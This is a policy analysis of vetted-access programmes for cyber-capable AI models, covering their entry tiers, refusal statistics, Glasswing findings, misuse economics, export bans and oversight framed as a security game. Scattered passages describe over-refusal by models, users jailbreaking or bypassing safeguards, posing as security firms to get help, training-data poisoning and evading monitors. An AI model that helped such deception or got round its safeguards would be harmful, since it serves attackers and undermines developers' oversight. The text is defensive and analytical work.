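| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

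An individual needs a physical passport, driving licence or identity card and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number.

Red Team Access requires more. A testing firm must have, in its own name, either the authority to assign CVE numbers, full membership in an international forum of incident response teams, a testing accreditation, or a recent credit for finding a CVE. A smaller firm with none of these must instead have been in business for at least a year, employ two or more testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply a recent client reference, contract or test report. An in-house team must document its employer's security programme, name its leader, show evidence of its skills, and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. Anthropic and the US government jointly review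 every applicant for Specialized Access.

An honest tester collects most of this evidence through ordinary work, while an impostor would have to build a business first. The CVE credit looks like the weak point, because a hostile group with real skills could find a flaw and report it, and AI models have made flaws much easier to find. The ShinyHunters affiliate who claimed to have earned bug bounties would have had a similar record. Anthropic warns that meeting the listed conditions doesn't guarantee approval.

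Defense Access has the least demanding entry requirements but offers the same models as the other tiers. Someone with a passport and a believable account of their work could be using Mythos 5.1 within days, with fewer safeguards than the public gets on weaker models. The tier doesn't permit exploit development, so its safety depends partly on how well the remaining safeguards distinguish confirming a flaw from exploiting it.

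All three tiers prohibit mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The last prohibition stops only people who admit their purpose. Approved users may still get refusals, even for work their tier allows. The programme relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so a vetted tester who asks about pathogens gets the same treatment as anyone else. Biologists can apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* mentions as another way to access the model.

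Members must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. Organizations that already had an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work. Anthropic therefore blocks less and relies more on monitoring.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI started with a pilot in February, announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. It offered access based on identity and trust, and reserved more permissive models for researchers and teams it invited. It also committed $10 million in credits to people with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

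In August OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the outer layer of cyber guardrails from general models and is meant for most defenders. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's test of advanced requests also covered the previous specialist model:

| Access | Model | Advanced requests completed |
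|---|---|---|
| Public | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialist model | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Vetted professionals using the older specialist model could still expect it to refuse more than four in ten requests for this kind of work. Security researchers had complained about these refusals, and OpenAI trained the new model to refuse less.

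Blue helps more with everyday defence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Blue raised the completion rate of both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to 100% on finding, analysing and patching flaws. Blue therefore suits a team that repairs its own software, but a penetration tester who must prove a flaw is exploitable will probably need Red.

One of OpenAI's sample requests shows how much Red relies on admitting the right people. The user asked for a program that gets around the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the browser's stored cookies. These cookies can keep a person logged in to websites, so a thief could use the program to take over accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with the request, and the other models refused.

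A more permissive model can be worse at some tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but scored lower at finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes the lower score to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter reports. A team that mainly finds flaws and describes them to programmers might therefore gain little from Red.

By late November 2026 OpenAI had made access depend on the model as well as the tier:

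| Model | Refusals with Daybreak Blue | Refusals with Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard, unless the user's organization also has Red | Reduced |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Reduced |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced, after separate approval |

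So the same approval unlocks less on stronger models. That makes sense, because an attacker has reason to put more effort or money into a disguise to get access to a stronger model. OpenAI has also narrowed who can apply for Red. In August, approved individuals could get Red as well as Blue. By late November, only organizations could apply for Red, though a few individuals still had it as an exception.

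### Stricter refusals for suspicious accounts

A developer can also use what it knows about a user to tighten safeguards. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to have a second, stricter refusal boundary for higher-risk accounts, which rules out most of the dual-use cybersecurity help the model would normally give. OpenAI also has its monitoring systems consider more context for those users. Astra has a similar adjustable boundary for biology.

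A verification programme gives newcomers no privileges until they prove they qualify, while a system of flags treats them as ordinary users until they do something suspicious. To avoid a flag, a misuse actor therefore only has to look like an average user, not like a professional. An actor who is flagged or banned can also start again with a new account, unless the developer recognizes the person behind it.

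With flags, most users don't have to prove anything, but the flags must catch a large share of the harmful ones. Suppose the developer in the earlier example helps all 1,000 users except those it flags, and wrongly flags 5% of the testers. It gains about 940 points from helping the other testers and loses 200 for each saboteur it misses. It must therefore flag at least six of the ten saboteurs to do better than refusing everyone. Flagging is less demanding in Astra's case, because the ordinary boundary already withholds the most dangerous help from everyone, so a missed saboteur should do less harm.

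Among honest users, those whose work looks like an attack are probably the most likely to be flagged. A tester without approval may therefore start with ordinary safeguards and end up with stricter ones for doing their job. Flags work better alongside verification in such cases, because proof of the tester's identity and work gives the developer a reason to remove the flag.

### What Project Glasswing's partners found

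The best evidence on the benefits of selective access comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations that build or maintain critical software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, with up to $100 million in free use. In June it added about 150 more organizations.

According to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026), the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. More than 33,000 flaws have so far been rated high or critical in severity. The partners' figure comes from a survey of a limited number of them. Extrapolating from their answers, Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times larger, but the partners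 with the most to report may have been the most likely to answer.

None of these totals shows what the partners would have found without access. They already employed some of the best security teams in the world, and some could have used other models. Anthropic's first progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), offers two partial comparisons. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. When Mozilla tried Mythos Preview on Firefox 150, it discovered and repaired 271 vulnerabilities, over ten times its total for Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

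The Firefox comparison is the more useful of the two because it includes an alternative. But the Firefox versions differed, and so may have the time and computing power Mozilla spent on each. Anthropic had also released stronger public models since Opus 4.6. Business customers used one of these, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for them. A fair test of what verified access adds would give similar teams the same budget and code, with some using Mythos under relaxed safeguards and others using the best public model.

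OpenAI's main example is even weaker evidence. GPT-5.6-Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, which together let an attacker corrupt memory and escape one of its protective barriers. But the people using the model were OpenAI's own researchers, who didn't need a verification programme to get it.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

A vulnerability that a defender has found remains just as useful to an attacker until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. The public record on fixes is much less impressive than the record on discoveries. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software. Between early September and early November, the total rose by 11,813 to 37,966, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15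 to 217. The number of duplicates rose from two to 1,670.

This ledger covers Anthropic's own scanning, not the partners' 129,000 vulnerabilities. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly patch their own products without appearing in the ledger, and argues that VulnCheck overinterprets some of the numbers. The ledger may also be out of date, since VulnCheck itself counted 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes it lists.

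*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a burden on the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low in severity. By October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate findings and was sending thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them.

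When Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission, a broader effort to support defenders, it conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. If repairs are the bottleneck, the number of discoveries overstates how much security the next defender admitted to a verification programme adds. Money and staff for repairs may add more. Anthropic has begun to pay for some of this work. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a $35 million fund of Claude credits for organizations that help maintainers secure their software.

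Contract terms can also limit the benefit of access, by stopping a partner that finds a flaw from warning others who are exposed to it. Quartz (2026) reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic in May arguing that no contract should stop an organization from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

### Delay and exclusion

The $2 fee for an identity check is a minor burden compared with the wait for verification. Two days is quick for a review, but one of the ShinyHunters takeovers took about three hours, so a security team has to get verified before it needs the access. An organization that reaches Claude through a cloud provider waits about five more business days for Mythos after approval.

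The tester in the opening example must wait longer because the firm works for clients. The firm first needs Red Team Access, which has a two-week target, and then separate approval for its service, which takes about another week. Clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, never the model's raw output. A firm that offers several services needs approval for each.

Eligibility rules exclude some honest users from certain kinds of access. Anthropic offers independent researchers who apply as individuals only Defense Access, however good their record, and OpenAI currently offers individuals only Blue. A new two-person testing firm may have to wait a year before its registration is old enough. These rules are sensible if organizations are easier to hold responsible than individuals, but they favour established firms over newcomers who may be just as honest and skilled.

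Before there were published criteria, influence may also have helped organizations get access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A published list of requirements is a clear improvement because applicants at least know what to show. OpenAI also says that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access to Daybreak.

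Foreign users have had uneven access. In June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to organizations in more than fifteen countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were admitted. Ten days after the expansion, the US government barred foreign nationals from the newer Mythos 5. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was open only to some vetted US organizations until October, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum.

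Anthropic's guide to the new programme lists no nationality requirement. But Specialized Access requires a review with the US government, so a foreign company that wants to test its own country's power grid needs that government's cooperation. Some of the accepted accreditations are also national, such as the American FedRAMP and the British CHECK, though testers in many countries can earn the individual certificates. Wybitul suggested manual approval for researchers who cannot get the usual credentials, though this would take more of the reviewers' time.

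### Loss of privacy

*Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), an article in the French trade publication LeMagIT, describes the Cyber Verification Program as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance of their work in return for fewer filters. They give up more than an ordinary user would, because their conversations can contain their clients' secrets. A penetration tester's records may describe how to break into a bank, weeks before the bank fixes the flaw.

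Those records are useful for catching misuse but also valuable to a thief. Anthropic is preparing a system that will let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control. For now, testers whose client forbids outside storage of its data may be unable to use the programme unless they have an exemption. OpenAI's approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention either, and customers have to arrange that separately.

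Individuals verify their identity with a passport or licence and perhaps a selfie, which ties all their later requests to a legal name. That may deter an honest researcher who studies a government's spyware from inside that country as readily as it deters a criminal. Wybitul recommends monitoring tools that summarize how people use a model without exposing individual conversations, but an investigator checking whether a tester exceeded a client's permission will usually have to read that tester's requests.

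### Insiders and stolen accounts

Vetting establishes who a user is only at the time of approval. OpenAI's analysis of threats to Astra covers stolen trusted accounts, approved access used for work outside the agreed scope, and users who combine individually permitted steps, across several sessions or accounts, into an attack.

Both companies require protection against credential theft. OpenAI made hardware security keys compulsory for individual Daybreak accounts from September 2026. Anthropic's Defense Access requires members to replace access keys for software at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will no longer accept long-lived keys. The ShinyHunters attackers used one stolen AI key for about three weeks. A seven-day limit would have cut them off much sooner, but it would not have stopped an attack that took three hours.

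Better login protection doesn't help much if an intruder controls a tester's computer while the tester is logged in. Anthropic requires Red Team members to use devices their organization controls and to restrict outgoing network connections. Only Specialized Access also requires managed devices with malware protection. Organizations attest to their own compliance, so the guarantee depends on how carefully and honestly they answer.

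Insiders are harder to guard against because their credentials are real. For the two higher tiers, organizations must attest to background checks. They can add people without a new application, as long as those people belong to the team named in the original application and the number stays under the cap. On Anthropic's Team plan, which offers only Defense Access, the relaxed safeguards apply to everyone in the organization. Much of the vetting therefore falls to employers, who know their staff better than Anthropic does but may care less about harm to strangers.

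Caps limit this risk within each organization. If each approved user had a one-in-1,000 chance per year (an invented figure) of turning hostile or losing control of an account, a team of 75 would have about a 7% chance of at least one failure a year, and a team of 25 about 2.5%. But the programme has no stated cap on its total number of users. At the same rate, a thousand teams of 75 would produce about 75 failures a year, so monitoring must stay strong even if the vetting is excellent.

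### No published error rates

Neither Anthropic's guide to the Cyber Verification Program nor OpenAI's public descriptions of Daybreak give error rates for vetting, that is, how many honest applicants the companies turn away and how many misuse actors they admit. OpenAI's 95% figure measures how often a model helps users after approval, not whether those users should have been approved.

False rejections are easier to study than false approvals. A developer could have independent reviewers check a random sample of rejected applications, or record how many applicants are approved when they reapply with better documents. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which helps honest people but also lets an impostor learn what kind of evidence works.

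False approvals are harder to count, because a successful impostor looks like any other member until something goes wrong. A developer could pay testers to apply with invented firms, borrowed identities and purchased CVE credits, much as it pays people to look for jailbreaks. The testers' success rate would not give the rate for real saboteurs, who might be better or worse at getting in, but the test would at least show how much a convincing disguise costs. The developer could repeat it whenever a stronger model made access more valuable.

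## Does the result carry over to deployed AI models?

Only part of the result carries over. In Collins and Brown's network, knowing what an adversary wants helps most against adversaries of moderate strength. For a deployed model, checking who a user is likewise helps most when a misused answer would do moderate harm. In the network, a worst-case defence is also nearly optimal against weak adversaries. This usually isn't true for a deployed model, because refusing everyone to stop a weak misuse actor prevents little harm and denies honest users a great deal of help.

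### What each part of the network stands for

| In the network | In deployment | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Developer | Well: both commit first, and the adversary responds |
| Agents | People and systems that misuse could harm | Loosely: a fraudster's victims don't copy their neighbours |
| Number of impostors | Harm that a misuse actor can do with the model's help | Loosely: this also depends on skill, the model and the safeguards |
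| Malicious type | Saboteur | Well |
| Advertiser type | Fraudster | Partly: neither cares about the damage, but a fraudster is harder to distract |
| One network, chosen beforehand | Safeguards | Poorly: a developer can treat users differently and change its rules later |
| No counterpart | Honest users who want answers | Not at all |

COMPLETE does so well against an advertiser because of its decoys. A developer has no large stock of worthless targets that a fraudster values as highly as real ones. If knowing a user's intent is valuable to a developer, most of that value has to come from something other than decoys.

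The largest mismatch is that the network has no counterpart to the honest users in the last row. In the earlier example, welfare without impostors is 300 under LINE, SPARSE and COMPLETE, so a worst-case design lowers welfare only when an adversary of the other type appears. By contrast, a developer that refuses every request to find a flaw in server code denies honest users help every day, including days when nobody who asks means any harm.

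### One harmful request in 1,000

An illustrative example shows what honest users do to the result. Of every 1,000 people who send a certain dual-use request, one means harm. An answer is worth 1 point when it goes to an honest user and costs *H* points when it goes to the harmful one, so *H* plays the part that the number of impostors played in the network. The developer can answer everyone, block everyone or check users first. The check passes 80% of honest users and 5% of harmful ones, and the paperwork costs each honest user who passes 0.1 points. The average payoffs per 1,000 requests are

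- answer everyone: 999 − *H*;
- check: 999 × 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.05*H* = 719.28 − 0.05*H*;
- block everyone: 0.

Compared with answering everyone, the check gives up 279.72 points of honest use and prevents 95% of the harm. It is the better policy once 0.95*H* exceeds 279.72, or *H* exceeds about 294. Compared with blocking everyone, it is better as long as 0.05*H* is below 719.28, or *H* is below about 14,400. This upper limit is high, even though the check lets through one harmful user in twenty, because harmful users are rare. For each one who passes, nearly 16,000 honest users also pass and gain 0.9 points each.

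| *H* | Answer everyone | Check | Best policy | Value of the check | Regret of blocking everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 899 | 714 | Answer | 0 | 899 |
| 500 | 499 | 694 | Check | 195 | 694 |
| 1,000 | −1 | 669 | Check | 669 | 669 |
| 5,000 | −4,001 | 469 | Check | 469 | 469 |
| 14,000 | −13,001 | 19 | Check | 19 | 19 |
| 20,000 | −19,001 | −281 | Block | 0 | 0 |

As *H* increases, the value of the check rises and then falls, as the value of knowing the adversary's type does in the network. The check is most valuable when *H* is 999, where a developer without it would be indifferent between answering everyone and blocking everyone.

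The last column differs greatly from the network results. A maximin developer treats whoever is asking as the harmful user, so it blocks everyone whenever *H* is positive. The regret of the worst-case choice is therefore largest against weak adversaries, whereas in the network it is close to zero against them. When *H* is 100, blocking everyone loses 999 points of honest use to prevent 100 points of harm. A uniform policy is still best at that end of the table, but it is the lenient one.

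The exception is a safeguard that barely burdens honest users. Anthropic's newest weapons classifiers refuse about 0.05% of traffic. Suppose a filter refuses that share of honest requests and stops 90% of harmful ones. It loses half a point per 1,000 requests, so it is worth having once *H* exceeds 0.6. In that case the worst-case safeguard is nearly optimal against weak actors, as Collins and Brown found. Because the filter lets through only a tenth of the harm, both thresholds for adding a check also rise about tenfold, to roughly 2,900 and 144,000, provided the filter catches impostors who pass the check as often as it catches other malicious users.

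Such filters are feasible for weapons chemistry but not for the server code, where the penetration tester and the saboteur send the same words.

### How errors narrow the range

If the check were free and never wrong, the developer would gain the smaller of *H* and 999 from it, so the gain would never fall as *H* grew. The upper threshold exists only because some harmful users pass the check. A developer above that threshold can therefore fix the problem with a better check, whereas an operator facing a very strong adversary would need a new design.

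The next table keeps everything else the same and lets more harmful users pass.

| Share of harmful users who pass | *H* above which checking beats answering everyone | *H* above which blocking everyone beats checking | Highest value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 280 | None | 719 |
| 1% | 283 | 71,928 | 709 |
| 5% | 294 | 14,386 | 669 |
| 20% | 350 | 3,596 | 519 |
| 40% | 466 | 1,798 | 320 |
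| 60% | 699 | 1,199 | 120 |
| 72% | 999 | 999 | 0 |

The range narrows almost entirely because the upper threshold falls. An increase from 5% to 20% cuts the upper threshold by three quarters and barely changes the lower one. The range closes at 72% because the check preserves 72% of the value of honest use (0.8 × 0.9) and has to stop a larger share of the harm than of the benefit.

A check that relies on users' unverified claims belongs near the bottom of the table. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, describes the espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-backed group attacked about 30 organizations. The group got Claude's help by posing as a reputable security company doing authorized tests.

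The lower threshold depends on how the check treats honest users. The check loses 279.72 points, about 200 from honest users who fail it and 80 from the paperwork of those who pass. A developer that wants checking to be worthwhile at lower levels of harm should therefore reduce wrongful rejections before shortening the forms.

### Different safeguards for different users

Collins and Brown's operator has to build one network regardless of who comes, whereas an AI developer can answer a verified tester while refusing a stranger or giving them a partial answer. In the example, the developer blocks everyone who fails the check. If those people instead receive a partial answer that gives honest users 60% of the benefit and lets harmful users do 10% of the harm, the figures used earlier, the payoff is 839 − 0.145*H*. This mixed policy is the best of the four when *H* is between about 190 and 1,260.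 Above that range, partial answers allow too much harm, and blocking everyone who fails is better. Information therefore becomes worth having at a lower level of harm when safeguards can vary.

Several researchers have proposed systems of this kind. Linder and colleagues, whose framework judges a request by its content alone, suggest extending it with tiers that run from basic registration to full identity checks. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would sort the AI systems themselves into three tiers:

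- systems for learning, which anyone could use anonymously;
- systems for research and development, for registered users;
- the most capable systems, for vetted organizations only.

They would have regulators rather than developers run the scheme. Each system goes into the highest tier indicated by any of four criteria: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. This amounts to a worst-case rule for classifying systems, combined with type-tailored access for users. One drawback is that a tester may need a top-tier system for a modest job.

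### Many misuse actors at once

The operator in the network faces a single adversary of unknown type, with a 43% chance that it is an advertiser. A developer faces fraudsters and saboteurs at the same time, so its prior describes the mix of adversaries. For small harms, this makes acting on the average safer for the developer than for the operator. Over a million requests, the developer will lose roughly the expected amount to petty fraud, much as an insurer does with claims, and no single case will ruin it.

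When a model attracts many misuse actors, it is also nearly certain that at least one is of the worst type. If one misuse actor in 1,000 is a saboteur and a model attracts 5,000 misuse actors, the chance that at least one is a saboteur is over 99%. It therefore no longer helps the developer to ask whether the adversary is malicious, but it can still ask what share of its users are malicious, or which ones. The answers to these two questions differ a good deal in value.

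Suppose *H* is 2,000 and the developer thinks it equally likely that one request in 1,000 or one in 10,000 is harmful. Without a check, its best policy is to block everyone, which yields zero points. Learning the true share would be worth 400 points per 1,000 requests, because the developer could answer everyone if the share is the lower one. With the check from the example, the developer averages 665 points without knowing the share, and learning it adds only 45. Surveys of misuse and checks on individuals are therefore partial substitutes. A developer with a good way to identify users has less need to know how common the bad ones are, which helps because case reports are a poor guide to that.

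### Harms that nobody can price

The thresholds are useful only to a developer that can tell which side of them *H* falls on. A developer may be able to estimate *H* to within a factor of ten for fraud, but it has no hope of a useful estimate for attacks that could kill thousands of people. Suppose an honest answer is worth $10 and the worst misuse would do $100 billion of damage. Using the same check is then better than blocking everyone only if fewer than one request in about 700 million comes from somebody who would use the answer to cause that damage, and no record of past misuse could establish a rate that low.

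People also disagree about how much legitimate work they would give up for safety, even when they agree on the risk. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 pairings of a model with agent software on biological research tasks that included concealed threats. The models missed many threats, and refusal rates varied greatly between providers. The researchers concluded that there is no consensus on how much research value to give up for safety, and that better detection wouldn't settle what models should refuse.

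Minimax regret helps when a developer can at least put limits on *H*. Suppose *H* could be anything from 100 to 20,000. The largest regret is 281 for checking, 899 for blocking everyone and 19,001 for answering everyone, so a developer using minimax regret would choose the check. Under maximin, the developer would block everyone, because the check could end up 281 points below zero. Once *H* could exceed about 32,400, the check has a larger maximum regret than blocking everyone, so minimax regret also favors blocking everyone. The two rules therefore lead to the same choice among these three policies when the harm has no credible upper limit.

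### Better models and weaker actors

In the network, an adversary with more impostors can always do at least as much damage as one with fewer. With a deployed model, *H* should measure the harm an answer adds, and that doesn't always rise with the user's skill. If the model writes an exploit, an expert who could have written it in an afternoon gains little, and someone who can't run a program gains nothing. The added harm is probably largest for people whose skill is between those two levels.

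Linder and colleagues propose measuring something similar, the gap between what a user can already do and the expertise in the answer. They note that a developer often can't deduce this gap from a single prompt, so a check that reveals skill is useful even if it reveals nothing about intent. Proof of skill gives the developer reason to expect less added harm from a modest answer, but more from an answer that only a skilled person could exploit.

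A better model raises *H* by letting less skilled people put its answers to use. If *H* rises from 100 to 1,000, the developer in the example should stop answering everyone and introduce the check. But better models also make honest answers more valuable. If an honest answer becomes worth 10 points instead of 1, and the cost of the check rises in step, both thresholds rise tenfold and the developer should keep answering everyone. The case for tightening safeguards with each release therefore depends on harm growing faster than benefit. OpenAI suggested the opposite about GPT-5.6 Sol, which it described as better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. OpenAI still gave the model stronger safeguards because it wasn't sure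 of this assessment.

Stronger models can also push a developer past the upper threshold, both by raising the harm *H* and by lowering the threshold itself. Suppose *H* doubles from 2,000 to 4,000 and, because access is more valuable, harmful users disguise themselves better, so that 20% of them pass the check instead of 5%. If only 5% passed, the check would still be well worth using at the new level of harm. At 20%, the upper threshold is about 3,600, so the developer should block everyone until it has a better check.

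### Blocked actors can switch models

An adversary that fails against the operator's network has no other target, but a blocked misuse actor can try another company's model or download an open-weight one. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, based much of his criticism of the June 2026 restrictions on this point. He organized an open letter asking the US government to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter had 54 signatories when Poireault (2026) covered it in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*, and nearly 150 a day later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

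Stamos argued that the White House was alarmed by the model's ability to write a proof of concept, a short program showing that a flaw is real. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports the letter's claim that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do the same. The ban therefore did little to hinder attackers, while defenders lost their best tool in what Stamos called a race to fix bugs. Anthropic's own tests later supported the letter's claim about the other models.

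In the example, a developer without a check should block everyone once *H* exceeds 999. If a blocked attacker can do 95% of the harm with another model, answering adds only 5% of *H*, and the threshold rises to about 20,000. But if honest users can also recover 95% of what they lose by switching, the threshold falls back to 999. Switching therefore justifies leniency only if attackers find substitutes more easily than honest users do.

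The letter's claims that equivalent tools were widely available and that defenders had lost something irreplaceable are compatible. The bypass gave access to one modest ability, which other models shared, but the ban also removed everything else Fable 5 could do. An order aimed only at that ability would have been much harder to criticize on these grounds.

The government's defenders mostly answered a different complaint. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass and that the controls were meant to force it to (ANI, *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI*, 2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). If the aim was to pressure Anthropic, a short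 ban might be worthwhile even though attackers had alternatives, but only if the bypass was worth fixing, which Stamos denied.

### What a delay is worth

A better reply is that a deeper bypass than the first could have exposed an ability that attackers could not easily get elsewhere. Stamos conceded to Axios that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attack chains, and Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.

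Later tests support the premise that substitutes were inferior. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes that test AI models examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly less capable than the newest leading models. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). GPT-5.5 was a closer match for Mythos Preview, but Cody notes that it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten, while Mythos Preview succeeded more often. GPT-5.5 was also a hosted model, so its developer could watch for attackers and ban them.

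The reply holds only for a limited time, though. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched the June model, released roughly five months earlier, on three new simulated networks, the first open-weight model to do so. This fits general estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity, which are four to seven months in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and six to seven in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. An open-weight model's own safeguards are little obstacle. Toh and Jain cite research in which undoing the safety training of one such model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, cost less than $200 in computing.

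Withholding a model's most dangerous help therefore delays attacks more than it prevents them. The delay is still useful if defenders can use the months they gain. In that case, Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes too far in concluding from the progress of open-weight models that limiting access no longer makes much sense. OpenAI's open letter of August 2026, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, calls this period of delay the "defenders' window" and urges companies and public services to repair weaknesses that have built up over years.

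The June ban made poor use of the window because it also took the model away from defenders. The reply to Stamos justifies strong safeguards on Fable 5 for the general public, but not removing Mythos 5 from vetted partners who were using it to find flaws. It is weak support even for withdrawing Fable 5, since Anthropic reports that the government's own testers judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Verified access works better than a ban here because it still delays attackers but lets at least some defenders use the model in the meantime.

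Anthropic has since included the availability of substitutes in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak scores low on "capability gain" if existing tools, including weaker models, could provide the same capability. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it.

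A single developer is right to measure its model's harm against what others offer, but this is risky when a whole industry does it. Suppose two companies have equally capable models and no one else's model is as good. Each can correctly reason that refusing would change nothing while the other answers, so both answer, even though refusing together would have stopped the attacker. A shared standard can prevent this if it measures the harm that all the companies could prevent together, but it can't do much about an open-weight model that has already been released.

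### Oversight as a Stackelberg security game

The Lotto and patrol models had nothing to do with AI, and neither does Collins and Brown's network. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, published in February, propose bringing the two fields together. They would treat the oversight of AI as a Stackelberg security game, with a defender who has too few resources to protect every target. The US Federal Air Marshals, the Coast Guard and Los Angeles airport have all used such games to plan patrols. Kim and colleagues describe three applications to AI:

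| Stage | What the defender allocates | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Audits of the human ratings that teach a model how to behave | Corrupts some of the ratings |
| Evaluation | Human and AI reviewers, across fields such as coding, medicine and law | Exploits fields that reviewers neglect |
| Deployment | Models of differing ability and cost, across tasks | Sends harmful prompts to tasks that weaker models handle |

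The training game has the clearest attacker. Kim and colleagues cite research in which corrupting 1% to 5% of the ratings noticeably shifted a model's answers. They recommend partly random audits, concentrated on the ratings that influence the model most, because attackers can get past fixed-rule filters by staying just below the threshold. In the other two games, the attacker may only represent bad luck, and failures are assumed to occur wherever protection is weakest.

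None of the three games is about deciding which users to trust. The deployment game assigns models to tasks, not safeguards to people, and it has no honest users whom a strict safeguard would obstruct. The standard security game also assumes that protecting the target under attack never leaves the defender worse off, so the only problem is a shortage of protection. Refusals have nearly the reverse problem. A developer can screen every request for about 1% more computing, but is limited by the honest work that refusals would block.

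The game suits account monitoring much better. Human reviewers can't read every suspicious conversation, and a misuse actor who learns which kinds they skip will try to make his own look similar. Reviewers would be harder to evade if they chose conversations at random, with probabilities that reflect the harm at stake. Repeated attempts are also less of a problem for monitoring than for refusal, because a user who is caught loses the account.

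Kim and colleagues ran no experiments, and they describe problems that someone would have to solve before applying the result to deployed models. A model can fail in ways that nobody has listed, whereas the number of terminals at an airport is known. The defender needs a payoff for each failure, which in the training game means estimating how much a given piece of corrupted data changes the finished model. These payoffs must also give enough weight to rare disasters, rather than count average errors. And the defender would have to learn how attackers behave from a small number of recorded jailbreaks.

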